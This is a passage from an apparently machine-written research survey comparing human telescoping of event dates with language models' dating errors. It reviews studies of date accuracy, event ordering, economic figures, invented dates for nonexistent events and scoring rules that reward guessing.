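event of 2024: 0.69 × 2024 + 0.31 × 2015 ≈ 2021

She dates the old event five years too recently and the recent one three years too early, even though her memory alone is right on average for both. The old event has the larger error because it is further from 2015. Janssen and colleagues found the same pattern, with a large forward effect for remote events and a small backward effect for recent ones. How far her estimates shift toward 2015 also depends on how good her memory is.

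| Typical error of memory | Weight on memory | Average date for an event of 1998 | Average date for an event of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.97 | 1998 | 2024 |
| 4 years | 0.69 | 2003 | 2021 |
| 12 years | 0.20 | 2012 | 2017 |

If the prior is right about events in general, shrinkage lowers her typical error from 4 years to about 3.3, though it biases her dates for unusually old and unusually recent events. It can make her answers less accurate than her memory alone when the prior is wrong, for example because a quiz covers only the 1990s.

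### Predictions for language models

Nobody appears to have tested these accounts of telescoping on language models, so the predictions in the table are extrapolations from research on people. They assume that a model answers with a calendar date and that "memory" means whatever information its weights hold about an event.

| Account | Old events | Events shortly before the cutoff | More mentions in the training text |
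|---|---|---|---|
| Time compression, simplest version | Too recent, the oldest by the most | Almost no error | No effect |
| Accessibility | Too recent if famous, too early if obscure | Too early, because there is little text about them | Date moves later |
| Repetition | Too early if famous | Small error, because there has been little time for repetition | Date moves earlier |
| Unbiased errors with an upper limit | Errors in both directions | Too early | Errors shrink |
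| Boundaries and rounding | Answers pile up at round years | Too early | Errors and rounding shrink |
| Shrinkage toward a prior | Too recent | Too early | Date moves toward the true one |

Four of the six accounts predict that models will date events from shortly before the cutoff too early. Finding that error would therefore do little to show which account is right.

In the accounts with an upper limit, the size of the error depends on how close the event is to the limit. Larch, the invented model from the first section, has training text up to June 2025. Suppose its dates are off by about 6 months either way, but it never gives a date after June 2025. It will then date an event from March 2025 about 3 months too early on average. For an event from June 2024, a year before the limit, the average error is only about a third of a month. An error that comes from the limit alone should disappear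 quickly as events get older.

Shrinkage instead produces an average signed error of (1 − w) × (prior mean − true date), which changes steadily across the whole range of dates. With the numbers above, the error falls by 0.31 years for each year later the event occurred, and it reaches zero at the prior mean. A plot of signed error against true date would show a sloping line under shrinkage. If only the limit mattered, the line would stay near zero and drop suddenly close to the cutoff. This test works best with events about which the model has similar amounts of information, because w changes with that amount.

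Comparing famous and obscure events from the same year would distinguish between more of the accounts. Accessibility predicts that a model will date the famous events later than the obscure ones in every period, while repetition predicts that it will date them earlier. Under shrinkage, the direction of the difference depends on the period. Famous events from 1998 should get earlier dates on average than obscure ones, closer to 1998, and famous events from 2024 should get later dates, closer to 2024.

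A model's prior presumably reflects how often each year occurs in its training text. Tan, Ng and Bing (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models*, suggest that the text may mention years close to a model's release more often than others, though they did not count the mentions. The last months before the cutoff are an exception, because little of the text covers them. The prior mean should therefore fall before the cutoff, perhaps by years, and the model should assign dates that are too early to events that happened after that mean.

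The upper limit may also be earlier than the last text in the training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) measured the associative current year, the year at which a model's wording switches from past tense to present or future tense. In eight open models, it fell between two years before the training data cutoff and the cutoff year itself. If a model also uses that year as the present when it dates events, it should be less likely to assign later dates, even to events described in its training data. The measurement does not establish that models do this.

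The evidence closest to time compression comes from *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which asked 12 models, including GPT-4o, to rate how similar pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 were. Larger models tended to rate two years as more alike the further they lay from about 2025, roughly following a logarithmic scale centered on that year. The researchers chose 2025 as the center in advance, and a separate check put the center anywhere from 2010 to 2024 in the five models where it was fairly clear. The ratings also don't measure how well a model dates events, since it can rate 1631 and 1641 as almost identical and still know which events belong to which year.

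Rounding is likely to work differently in models. When people estimate how many days ago something happened, the round numbers they use are further apart for older events, which is how Huttenlocher and colleagues explain the bias toward the present. Round calendar years such as 1990, 2000 and 2010 are evenly spaced, so rounding to them should make answers cluster at those years without shifting them earlier or later overall. *Scientific Reasoning Does Not Reliably Translate Into Scientific Forecasting in Frontier AI* (2026) found that many models' predictions of future dates cluster around favored dates, most clearly around mid-2025 in Llama 3.3. A model asked how many years ago something happened may round to 5, 10 or 20 years, which could bring back the human bias, in addition to any error in the year the model assumes it is.

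### Where the comparison fails

People live through events in order, whereas developers usually mix old and new text during training, so a model may process an article from 2023 before one from 1998. This is the most obvious difference between them, but it is smaller than it seems, because people do not keep a dated record of their lives either. Friedman (1993) reviewed the research in *Memory for the Time of Past Events* and concluded that human memory has no single, natural code for time. Friedman argues in *Time in Autobiographical Memory* that people mostly reconstruct when something happened, and they are especially good at placing events within the patterns that structure their lives. The Dutch respondents who knew that their course had begun in September, but not in which year, were relying on such a pattern.

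Friedman distinguishes three kinds of information that people could use to date an event: how distant it feels, where it falls in a pattern such as the school year, and whether it came before or after something else. A model can get the second and third from text, through phrases such as "in the spring session" or "two weeks after the election". The feeling of distance has no clear counterpart in a model. A person's memory of an event weakens over time, so the amount of detail they remember gives some indication of the event's age. A model's knowledge does not fade in this way, because its weights stay the same.

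Training text can even reverse the link between detail and age. A person usually remembers more about last month than about the same month ten years ago, but a model has usually read less about the last month before its cutoff. This undermines two of Rubin and Baddeley's three assumptions, since models may know recent events worst and their dating errors may not grow with an event's age. Only the upper limit carries over, and for a model that limit is the end of the training data, not the present. If a user asks in December 2026 what happened in the last 12 months, the whole period falls after Larch's training data ends.

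Models can also learn dates by reading them. A model may have read the date of a famous event thousands of times, whereas someone trying to date a burglary rarely comes across a written statement of when it happened. More mentions then improve the model's estimate directly, so it doesn't have to infer the date from the amount of detail. News events fall in between, because people read their dates too. Experiments that ask people about public events are therefore a better comparison for models than surveys about crimes or house repairs.

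Coverage that continues for years after an event can also mislead a model. The nuclear accident at Fukushima happened in March 2011, but articles about it appeared for its tenth anniversary in 2021 and again in 2023, when Japan began to release treated water from the plant into the sea. If a model links the accident with the dates of those articles, it may date the accident too late. This error would resemble the accessibility effect, in which people date famous events too late, but that effect comes from how much people remember about an event, whatever the dates of the reports. Researchers could tell the two causes apart by comparing events with equally heavy coverage, some covered only at the time and others for many years afterward.

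Finally, a model reads and writes a date as a string of characters. Li and colleagues found that models' similarity ratings depended partly on how many digits two years shared, not only on how far apart they were. By that measure, 2014 is closer to 2024, which differs in one digit, than 2019 is to 2020, which differs in two. Models may therefore make errors of exactly ten years more often than errors of nine or eleven. None of the accounts of human memory predicts this pattern.

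## Tests that ask models to date and order events

Most of the predictions above concern whether a model dates events too early or too late, and how that changes with the age of the event. An obvious way to check them is to ask a model for the dates of many events, subtract the true dates and compare the errors across periods. Researchers have asked models for dates, but they have published little about the direction of the errors and apparently nothing about how it varies by period.

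### Dates for events on Wikipedia

The most direct test comes from Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*. They collected major events from 1750 to 2023 from Wikipedia's year pages and left out any description that mentioned a year. They gave six models short descriptions such as "Former Pope Benedict XVI dies at the age of 95" and used separate prompts to ask for the year, the month and year, and the full date, with 3,000 events for each prompt. The models all came out in 2023 or 2024 and answered without a search engine.

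| Model | Right year | Right month and year | Right day | Drop from year to day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 52.8% | 17.9% | 13.0% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.9% | 22.2% | 24.6% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 70.5% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 53% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 75.4% | 30.9% | 36.0% | 52% |
| Command R+ | 75.5% | 47.2% | 38.7% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 77.0% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 27% |

The last column is calculated from the scores. The paper gives a drop of 43 percent for Gemma 2, which doesn't match its own figures. Qwen 2.5 and Jamba 1.5 did worse on months than on days, even though anyone who knows the exact day of an event also knows the month, so the month scores must partly reflect the prompts, the choice of events or the scoring. Wallat and colleagues ran each test only once.

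Even the lowest score for days, Llama's 13 percent, is far above chance. Guessing at random within the correct year would give the right day about once in 365 tries, so most of Llama's correct answers must come from dates in its training text. The Dutch respondents in the timeline study, by contrast, could infer the month from the school calendar.

Wallat and colleagues describe the direction of the errors for only one model, Llama 3.1. Most of its answers were fairly close to the true year, but it dated many events too recently, and its worst answer was more than 300 years off. That answer was almost certainly too early. Even an event from 1750 dated to 2023 would be only 273 years too recent, so an error of more than 300 years in that direction would require a year in the future. The paper's list of date formats used by models also includes an answer in 1502, well before the oldest event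 in the test. A few very large errors toward the past could make the mean signed error negative even if most wrong answers were too recent, so it would be useful to report the median as well. The paper reports neither the mean signed error nor the median.

A model can also have learned a fact without being able to date it. Wallat and colleagues used 10,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, to ask models questions in two forms, such as who was the American president in 2005 and when Bush was president. When a model answered the first form correctly, it still missed the second between 47 and 68 percent of the time. The second form is stricter, because the answer is often a span of years, but the pattern also appears in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had stored more than 95 percent of them in some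 form. The failures were in recall, especially for rare facts and reversed questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which included GPT-5 in its tests, describes a question about the song at the top of the American chart on 13 July 2023. The model recalled the song and the change at number one but matched them to the wrong chart date.

Models, like people, do better on questions that use calendar dates than on questions that use relative ones. When Wallat and colleagues replaced a year with a phrase such as "5 years ago", models missed 28 to 50 percent of the questions they had answered correctly before. A wrong idea of the current year can't explain this, because the researchers counted back from the year each model had named as the present. The models could also do the subtraction when asked to do only that.

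### Which came first?

A model that can date two events should be able to put them in order. Wallat and colleagues gave models 3,000 pairs of events and asked whether it was true or false that the first happened before the second. GPT-4 was right for 54 percent of pairs from the same year, 70 percent of pairs ten years apart and 87 percent of pairs a century apart. Command R+ rose only from 53 to 70 percent. Llama 3.1 stayed at about 50 percent at every distance, no better than guessing. The paper's scores for the other three models are identical at distances of 1, 10 and 100 years, which looks like a copying error.

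Llama did worse than its own dates would have allowed. It gave the right year for 52.8 percent of events, so it should know both years for about 28 percent of pairs. If it had compared the years in those cases and guessed in the rest, it would have reached 64 percent:

0.528 × 0.528 ≈ 0.28
0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64

The question called for an immediate "true" or "false", and the models apparently did not recall the two years and compare them before answering. Not knowing the dates had little to do with the failure.

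Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, reach a similar conclusion with longer lists. They first checked that each model knew the relevant facts, then had it put shuffled names of American presidents in chronological order. GPT-4.1 got the exact order for 96 percent of lists with two names, 36 percent with ten, 10 percent with twenty and none with thirty. Its lists were still close to correct, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 at every length (1 would be perfect order). The mistakes were often in the middle, and Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman suggest that the memorable names at either end served as anchors, much like landmark events in a survey.

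When they could write out intermediate steps before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and GPT-5 at medium or high effort sorted lists of every length perfectly. GPT-5 at low effort got worse with longer lists, as GPT-4.1 did. The difference was even larger when a model first had to pick out the presidents from Ohio or Virginia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right names in 2 of 100 trials without extended thinking and in 98 with it. Ordering tests on models that answer immediately therefore underestimate how well the same kind of model can use the dates it knows. They also don't measure whether a model tends to place events too early or too late.

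### Economic figures and their release dates

Economic statistics are useful for studying small dating errors because each figure has an exact period and publication date. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for American figures going back to the 1940s and averaged ten answers to each question. The model's unemployment rates for the period since 1980 were typically off by only about 0.1 percentage points. Its figures for growth in gross domestic product (GDP) were still typically off by about 1 point in the 2010s, and they missed many of the swings from one quarter to the next.

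GDP is a difficult case partly because the government publishes a first estimate for each quarter and revises it later, so there are two right answers. Text that quotes a figure often doesn't identify the version. Crane and colleagues asked the model for each version separately and worked out which mixture of the two published figures best matched its answers.

| Figure requested | Weight on the first estimate | Weight on the revised figure |
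|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 66% | 34% |
| Revised figure | 41% | 59% |

The model leaned toward the right version but never separated the versions. Its account of what people knew at the time therefore included a figure that nobody knew until years later.

Neighboring quarters seem to blend in the same way. Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question. If it had, its errors should not have depended on whether growth in the next quarter surprised professional forecasters. A simple comparison showed no connection. But once they controlled for growth in the current and earlier quarters and for the forecast itself, a surprise of one percentage point in the next quarter was associated with a model estimate 0.27 points higher for 1960 to 1989 and 0.16 points higher for the years since 1990, excluding 2020. With 2020 included, the effect over the whole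 period disappeared. They call the evidence preliminary, since it also assumes the forecasters used the available information well.

In their regression for the period since 1990, an extra point of growth in the previous quarter went with an estimate about 0.15 points higher, nearly the same as for a surprise in the next quarter. If the model had tended to place figures too late or too early, one neighboring quarter should have had more influence than the other. The result looks more like imprecision about which quarter a figure belongs to, with errors equally likely in both directions, as in Rubin and Baddeley's account of human memory.

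Crane and colleagues then tested release dates directly. For each day in the 60 weeks from 1 January 2014, they told the model to assume it was 5 p.m. on that day and asked for the latest month with published data. They did this for 13 series, including consumer prices and retail sales, and called a series a problem on any day when more than half of the ten answers named a month that was not yet out. Consumer prices were the worst series, with problems on just under 7 percent of days. But the problems fell on different days for different series, so on 20.2 percent of days there was at least one. Even a rate of 1.7 percent per series would be enough for that if the errors were independent:

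1 − 0.983¹³ ≈ 0.20

The paper's abstract describes the model as "likely" to make such a mistake on any given day. That word is too strong for a rate of one day in five, although the count leaves out days when only a minority of the answers were premature.

Some of the mistakes came from relying on a pattern. The unemployment report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, and for early January 2015 the model answered as if it had come out on the 2nd, when it came out on the 9th. Friedman found people relying on patterns in much the same way.

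A premature answer in effect dates the release too early, and a stale answer, which overlooks a recent release, dates it too late. Stale answers were more common overall, so the model's average error was probably toward forward telescoping. But the direction depended on the instructions. Some of the model's written reasoning described a conservative approach to judging whether data were out. Crane and colleagues then told it to name the new month whenever it was at least 51 percent sure. For construction spending, stale answers fell, premature ones rose to about the same level, and accuracy improved. For consumer prices, where the two had been balanced, stale answers almost vanished, but premature ones increased and accuracy fell.

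A model's errors can change direction even when what it knows stays the same. Huttenlocher and colleagues made a similar point about people, whose answers could be biased even when their memories were not. If someone measures the direction of a model's errors with only one prompt, the result may reflect the prompt rather than the model's knowledge.

### Present-day answers to questions about the past

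In conversations, models can also answer a follow-up question for the wrong year. If a user asks who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2012 and then who was deputy prime minister at that time, the second answer should still be about 2012. In *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026) built ChronoScope, a collection of more than 1.4 million such chains of questions from Wikidata. They counted how often models gave the 2025 answer when the historical answer was different.

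Even when shown the correct earlier answers, GPT-4 wrongly gave the present-day answer 16 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 percent and GPT-3.5 23 percent. Six models with openly available weights did so 2 to 8 percent of the time. Atri and colleagues think that stronger models may have firmer knowledge of the present, which is harder for a conversation to override. A simpler possible explanation is that the open models knew fewer of the present-day answers, since they got fewer questions right in general. Every model got more than half of its answers wrong, so most of the mistakes were probably of other kinds, although Atri and colleagues describe present-day answers as the dominant error.

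Viewed as a dating error, this bias toward the present is the opposite of forward telescoping. A model that names the deputy prime minister of 2025 when asked about 2012 has attached a fact to a date 13 years too early. But the error may not involve a misdated event. The model may have learned exactly when each person held the post and failed to apply the year in the question.

Models also sometimes give an outdated fact for a later year. Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024), in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, asked older models about facts that change from year to year, such as which team an athlete played for. One model answered that Tom Brady, an American football player, was with the New England Patriots in 2020, although he had moved to Tampa Bay that year after 20 years in New England. The three models they examined missed the most recent change for 9 to 19 percent of subjects.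 Much more often, the models gave the same answer for every year, which happened in 21 to 67 percent of cases.

Wallat and colleagues also counted answers that were right for a neighboring period, which made up 4 to 6 percent, but they did not count earlier and later periods separately. The paper describes the errors in its three examples as all backward. For instance, when asked which film won seven Oscars in 1994, one model named *Forrest Gump*, which won its Oscars in 1995. Three examples are far too few to establish a tendency, but a separate count would have been easy to make from the same data.

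### Writing in the style of the past

No published test of remembered dates appears to report signed errors in years for models released in 2026. The closest is a test of writing in *Chronologic*, where Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 866 questions from viewpoints between 1831 and 1930, such as that of an American fashion writer in the 1870s. They also trained a smaller model on texts from 1700 to 2020 to estimate when a passage was written, then subtracted the requested date from its estimate for each answer. A positive error means the answer sounded too modern.

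| Model | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | +27.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.9 |

The improvement over two years is large, but it is hard to say whether models have become better at dating events, because a model can know exactly when the American Civil War began and still write about it like a modern textbook. Fine-tuning can change how a model writes without improving what it knows. After GPT-4.1 was trained on only 340 examples based on historical texts, its error fell from 27.5 years to 2.9, but its score on questions of historical knowledge dropped from 69 to 63 percent.

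The most informative result here comes from Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1930. Its basic version can't be pulled toward the 2020s, yet its output still sounded 30 years too modern on average. Underwood and colleagues point out that its training data probably contains more text from the later decades, when publishers produced more books. Talkie's output seems to drift toward the kind of text most common in its training data, which is what shrinkage toward a prior would produce. But the years with the most text are also the last ones, so a pull toward the end of the data would look much the same.

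### Telescoping or shrinkage

Llama 3.1's tendency to date Wikipedia events too recently has the same ambiguity. Suppose one model moves every date 5 percent of the way toward 2023, as in the simplest version of time compression, and another moves every date 5 percent of the way toward 1990, as shrinkage would if 1990 were its typical year. The formulas differ only in the year that attracts the dates:

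compression: signed error = 0.05 × (2023 − true year)
shrinkage: signed error = 0.05 × (1990 − true year)

| Year of the event | Error under compression | Error under shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1775 | +12.4 years | +10.8 years |
| 1850 | +8.7 years | +7.0 years |
| 1925 | +4.9 years | +3.3 years |
| 2000 | +1.2 years | −0.5 years |
| 2020 | +0.2 years | −1.5 years |

For events spread evenly from 1750 to 2023, the average error is 6.8 years in the first case and 5.2 in the second, so both models would seem to telescope forward, dating events later than they happened. The errors have opposite signs only for events after 1990, and even then they differ by less than two years, so a histogram that pools events from nearly three centuries can't distinguish between the two explanations.

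Neither formula can apply to every event, though. With 5 percent compression, a model would almost never give the exact year of an event more than about ten years old, but the six models gave the exact year for 53 to 77 percent of events. More plausibly, the dates of many events appear in the training data often enough for a model to repeat them, and any bias comes from the dates it has to estimate. Researchers looking for telescoping should therefore study the wrong answers separately, because a large share of exact answers will bring the average error close to zero whatever the cause of the bias.

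A compressed internal representation of time would not rule this out. Li and colleagues also found that, in ten open models, the neurons that respond most to years were least active for years around 2025, and their activity rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from that year. But neither this pattern nor the models' similarity ratings measure how well the models date events.

Llama's result is some evidence against two of the other accounts. If repetition made famous events seem older, the model should have dated a list of major events too early. If errors were unbiased apart from an upper limit at the cutoff, it should have dated old events too early about as often as too late. The result is compatible with the accessibility principle, under which well-known events seem recent, but nobody compared famous and obscure events from the same year. The evidence also comes from only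 one small model and a remark about its tendency to date events too late.

Most of the accounts predict that models give dates that are too early for events shortly before the cutoff. The tests support one assumption behind this prediction, that models know this period less well. In the 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues, accuracy on facts from 2010 to 2020 peaked in 2015 or 2017 and then declined, although the models' training text ran to 2021 or later. Crane and colleagues found that for most of their economic series, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors roughly doubled as the cutoff approached. Neither study measured whether the model placed events from this period too early or too late, and the answer about Tom Brady shows that a model can also respond as if a recent change had not happened yet.

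A test in another field shows how to check whether a model's bias varies with the age of the material. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) had six families of models read historical texts from Central Europe and rate the weather on a seven-point scale. The researchers recorded the direction of each error and compared centuries, using subsets of the data to balance warm and cold descriptions. They also removed clues to the period to see whether the models were relying on general expectations about that period. The bias changed with the century, but the trend accounted for only about 1 to 5 percent of the variation in the errors. If the trend in dating errors is as weak, a test with a few hundred events could easily miss it.

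## Invented dates

Most dating tests use well-documented events, so the date usually appears in a model's training text. When it doesn't, many models give an exact date anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

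They also asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three got the title wrong and, without being asked, added a year. They gave 2002, 2005 and 2007, but the correct year is 2001. All three errors are in the same direction, but three answers are too few to suggest forward telescoping.

### Facts that the training text states only once

Kalai and colleagues trace these answers first to pre-training. A model learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares this to sorting pet photos by the pet's birthday, which no algorithm could do, however advanced.

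The paper uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in a model's training text to estimate how often the model will get such facts wrong. The estimation method comes from Alan Turing. Suppose a training text contains ten statements of birthdays: four about Albert Einstein, four about Marie Curie and one each about two local politicians. Two of the ten are about people who appear only once, so Turing's method estimates that about 20 percent of further statements from the same source would be about somebody new. A model can't know those birthdays, and if it guesses, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate on questions from that source should therefore be about 20 percent. The errors are mainly about people the text never mentions, and the people it mentions once are used only to estimate how many such people there are.

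For a large training set, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit that holds with at least 99 percent probability. Here s is the share of statements about people who appear once, N is the number of statements, and 364 is the number of wrong birthdays for each person:

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ 364 − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ
for s = 0.20 and N = 100 million: 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Pre-training tends to keep it small, because a model with a large mismatch could predict the text better after a simple adjustment. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large, since people who write about a birthday usually state it. So a pre-trained model invents dates because it imitates its training text well. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*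 (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already derived a simpler limit that didn't include questions or "I don't know" answers.

The proof assumes that every possible answer is equally likely. That is roughly true of the day and month of a birth, but not of the year a Welsh village library opened, because a model can narrow the year down from what it has learned about the village or libraries in general. It may have good grounds for "the 1980s" but none for "14 May". An answer of "14 May 1987" would then have false precision, since it is more exact than the model's information allows.

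### How scoring rewards a guess

The limit applies to models straight out of pre-training. Post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is slightly better than the zero for declining.

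The paper proposes that tests deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how confident it should be before answering. If that threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The table compares a random guess at a birthday with a year to which a model assigns a 60 percent probability.

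| Confidence threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score, birthday guess | Expected score, year at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.003 | +0.60 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.99 | +0.20 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.99 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.97 | −3.00 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3. Even a mild penalty makes the birthday guess not worth making, while an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right is worth giving until the threshold passes 60 percent.

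Right-or-wrong scoring also encourages false precision. Suppose a model can narrow a birthday only to autumn, which has about 91 days. On a test that gives points only for the exact day, the true answer "some time in autumn" scores nothing, while "30 September" has about a 1-in-91 chance of earning a point.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much scoring contributes to invented dates. Researchers could measure this by training copies of one model under different scoring rules and comparing how often they invent dates, but the paper reports no such experiment.

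### Questions about events after the cutoff

Events after a model's training data ends are a natural test, because the model can't have read about them. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. They used drops in accuracy to estimate when each model's knowledge ended, and recorded how often it declined to answer.

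| Model | Declined, all questions | Declined, after the last drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% | 95% |
| Grok 4 | 18% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5% | 13% |

Gemma 3 4B attempted 87 percent of the questions about the period after its knowledge ended, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 1 percent. Since neither model could have learned much about that period, the difference must come largely from how their developers trained them to respond.

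Not every attempted answer contains an invented date. Many of the questions ask for a name or a score, and some answers are right by luck, as when a question about a tennis semi-final names both players. A model may also reject the question's premise. If a model is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and replies that he is still alive, the answer is wrong but contains no invented date.

On the other hand, the test made it easy for models to decline. The instructions were not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. People rarely add such instructions to a question, so models may decline less often in ordinary use. The figures are also for models from 2025 or earlier.

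### Events that never happened

A model asked about an event that never happened has no correct date to give. *HalluLens* (2025) included questions about made-up events, animals, medicines and products. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into a much larger set of more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names that did not appear in a text collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens.

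They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, when it happened or began, and where. Another model judged whether each reply declined to answer or treated the thing as real. The table shows how often models treated the thing as real in a sample of 1,200, which included festivals, elections, accidents and historical events.

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked for its date |
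|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 5% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 77% |

GPT-OSS-20B almost always doubted that the thing existed when asked about it directly, but accepted that it did more than half the time when asked for a date. A question such as "When did it happen?" presupposes that it happened. Invented dates are therefore not always due to a lack of information, because the model can doubt the same name when asked a different question.

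Larger models did not consistently invent fewer dates. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of invented dates fell from 32 percent in the smallest model to 10 percent in the second largest, then rose to 33 percent in the largest. All six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full set invented answers less often for questions about dates than for questions about places. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions with a narrower range of possible answers may produce fewer inventions.

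The judge counted any reply that treated the thing as real, so these rates are also not exact counts of invented dates. Some replies that declined still contained invented details. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Mistral 7B replied that it wasn't a widely known incident, then described a collision with a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that declined and found false information in 17 percent of them.

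Models treat made-up events like obscure real ones, which people ask about much more often. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, the rate at which models declined to answer about made-up names correlated at 0.76 with the rate for rare real names, but only at 0.32 with the rate for common ones. A model that gives a date for a nonexistent festival is therefore likely to invent one for a real festival that rarely appears in its training data.

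### Publication years in citations

Citations are a useful test of whether models get dates right because publishers record the correct year. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names for 931 papers and asked for full citations. The models searched the web for 97 percent of the papers, but searching did not make up for the lack of training text about recent ones. They gave the right year for 98.7 percent of highly cited papers, 88.3 percent of little-cited papers and 67.0 percent of papers from 2025 and 2026.

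The remaining third were not all invented years. Across all citation fields, including authors and page numbers, 10.1 percent of values were missing and only 1.8 percent were fabricated. GPT-5 fabricated the most (2.2 percent), and Claude left out the most (13.8 percent). Rao and Callison-Burch do not give this breakdown for years in each group of papers. They also never labeled a year as taken from a different paper, but it is hard to tell where a bare "2024" came from. When the year was wrong or missing, the journal and the paper's identifier usually were too, so the model had often failed to find the right record.

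People also get citations wrong. *GhostCite* (2026) notes that researchers had found incorrect publication years, and even nonexistent sources, in citations long before language models. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the share of fully correct citations rose from 51 to 78 percent when a program fetched a bibliographic record and the model used it to revise its first attempt.

### Whether invented dates cluster

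People who are unsure of a date tend to round it, so survey answers cluster at certain values. No published study appears to have tested whether the dates models invent cluster in the same way. The closest evidence concerns other numbers, and it is mixed.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that open models assign to each whole number when asked for a random one. Before post-training, models chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict. Afterward, they chose multiples of 10 at most about an eighth as often, and almost never chose the first or last number in the range. If models invent days of the month in the same way, they would rarely pick the 1st, 10th, 20th or 30th, which is the opposite of heaping.

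But an invented date only has to look plausible, whereas the answer to a request for a random number has to look random. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that when models make numerical errors, they overuse the digits most common in training text. By that logic, invented dates should favor the years and days that are common in that text, whether or not they are round. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai include New Year's Day and the middle of a month, but three dates are too few to show a pattern.

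Researchers could test whether models favor round dates by asking them for the dates of thousands of made-up events and counting the answers that fall on the first of a month or in a year ending in 0 or 5. If the answers were spread evenly, these shares would be about 3 percent and 20 percent. The dates of real events of the same kind would be a better comparison than an even spread, since elections and festivals are not spread evenly over the calendar.

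### The cost of declining

Penalties for wrong answers should make models decline more often, but they may then withhold correct answers too. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models would withhold many correct answers because they are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model can have this problem. If it is 60 percent confident in every answer and right 60 percent of the time, its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

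They simulated a well-calibrated model that answers every question and gets 25 percent wrong. To bring the errors down to 5 percent, it had to discard 52 percent of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would go from 75 right and 25 wrong to 36 right and at most 5 wrong (the table uses 5). Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score when answering everything | Score when declining if unsure |
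|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 36 |
| 1 | 50 | 31 |
| 3 | 0 | 21 |
| 9 | −150 | −9 |

Declining this often is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good, which may be true in a legal filing but not in a pub quiz.

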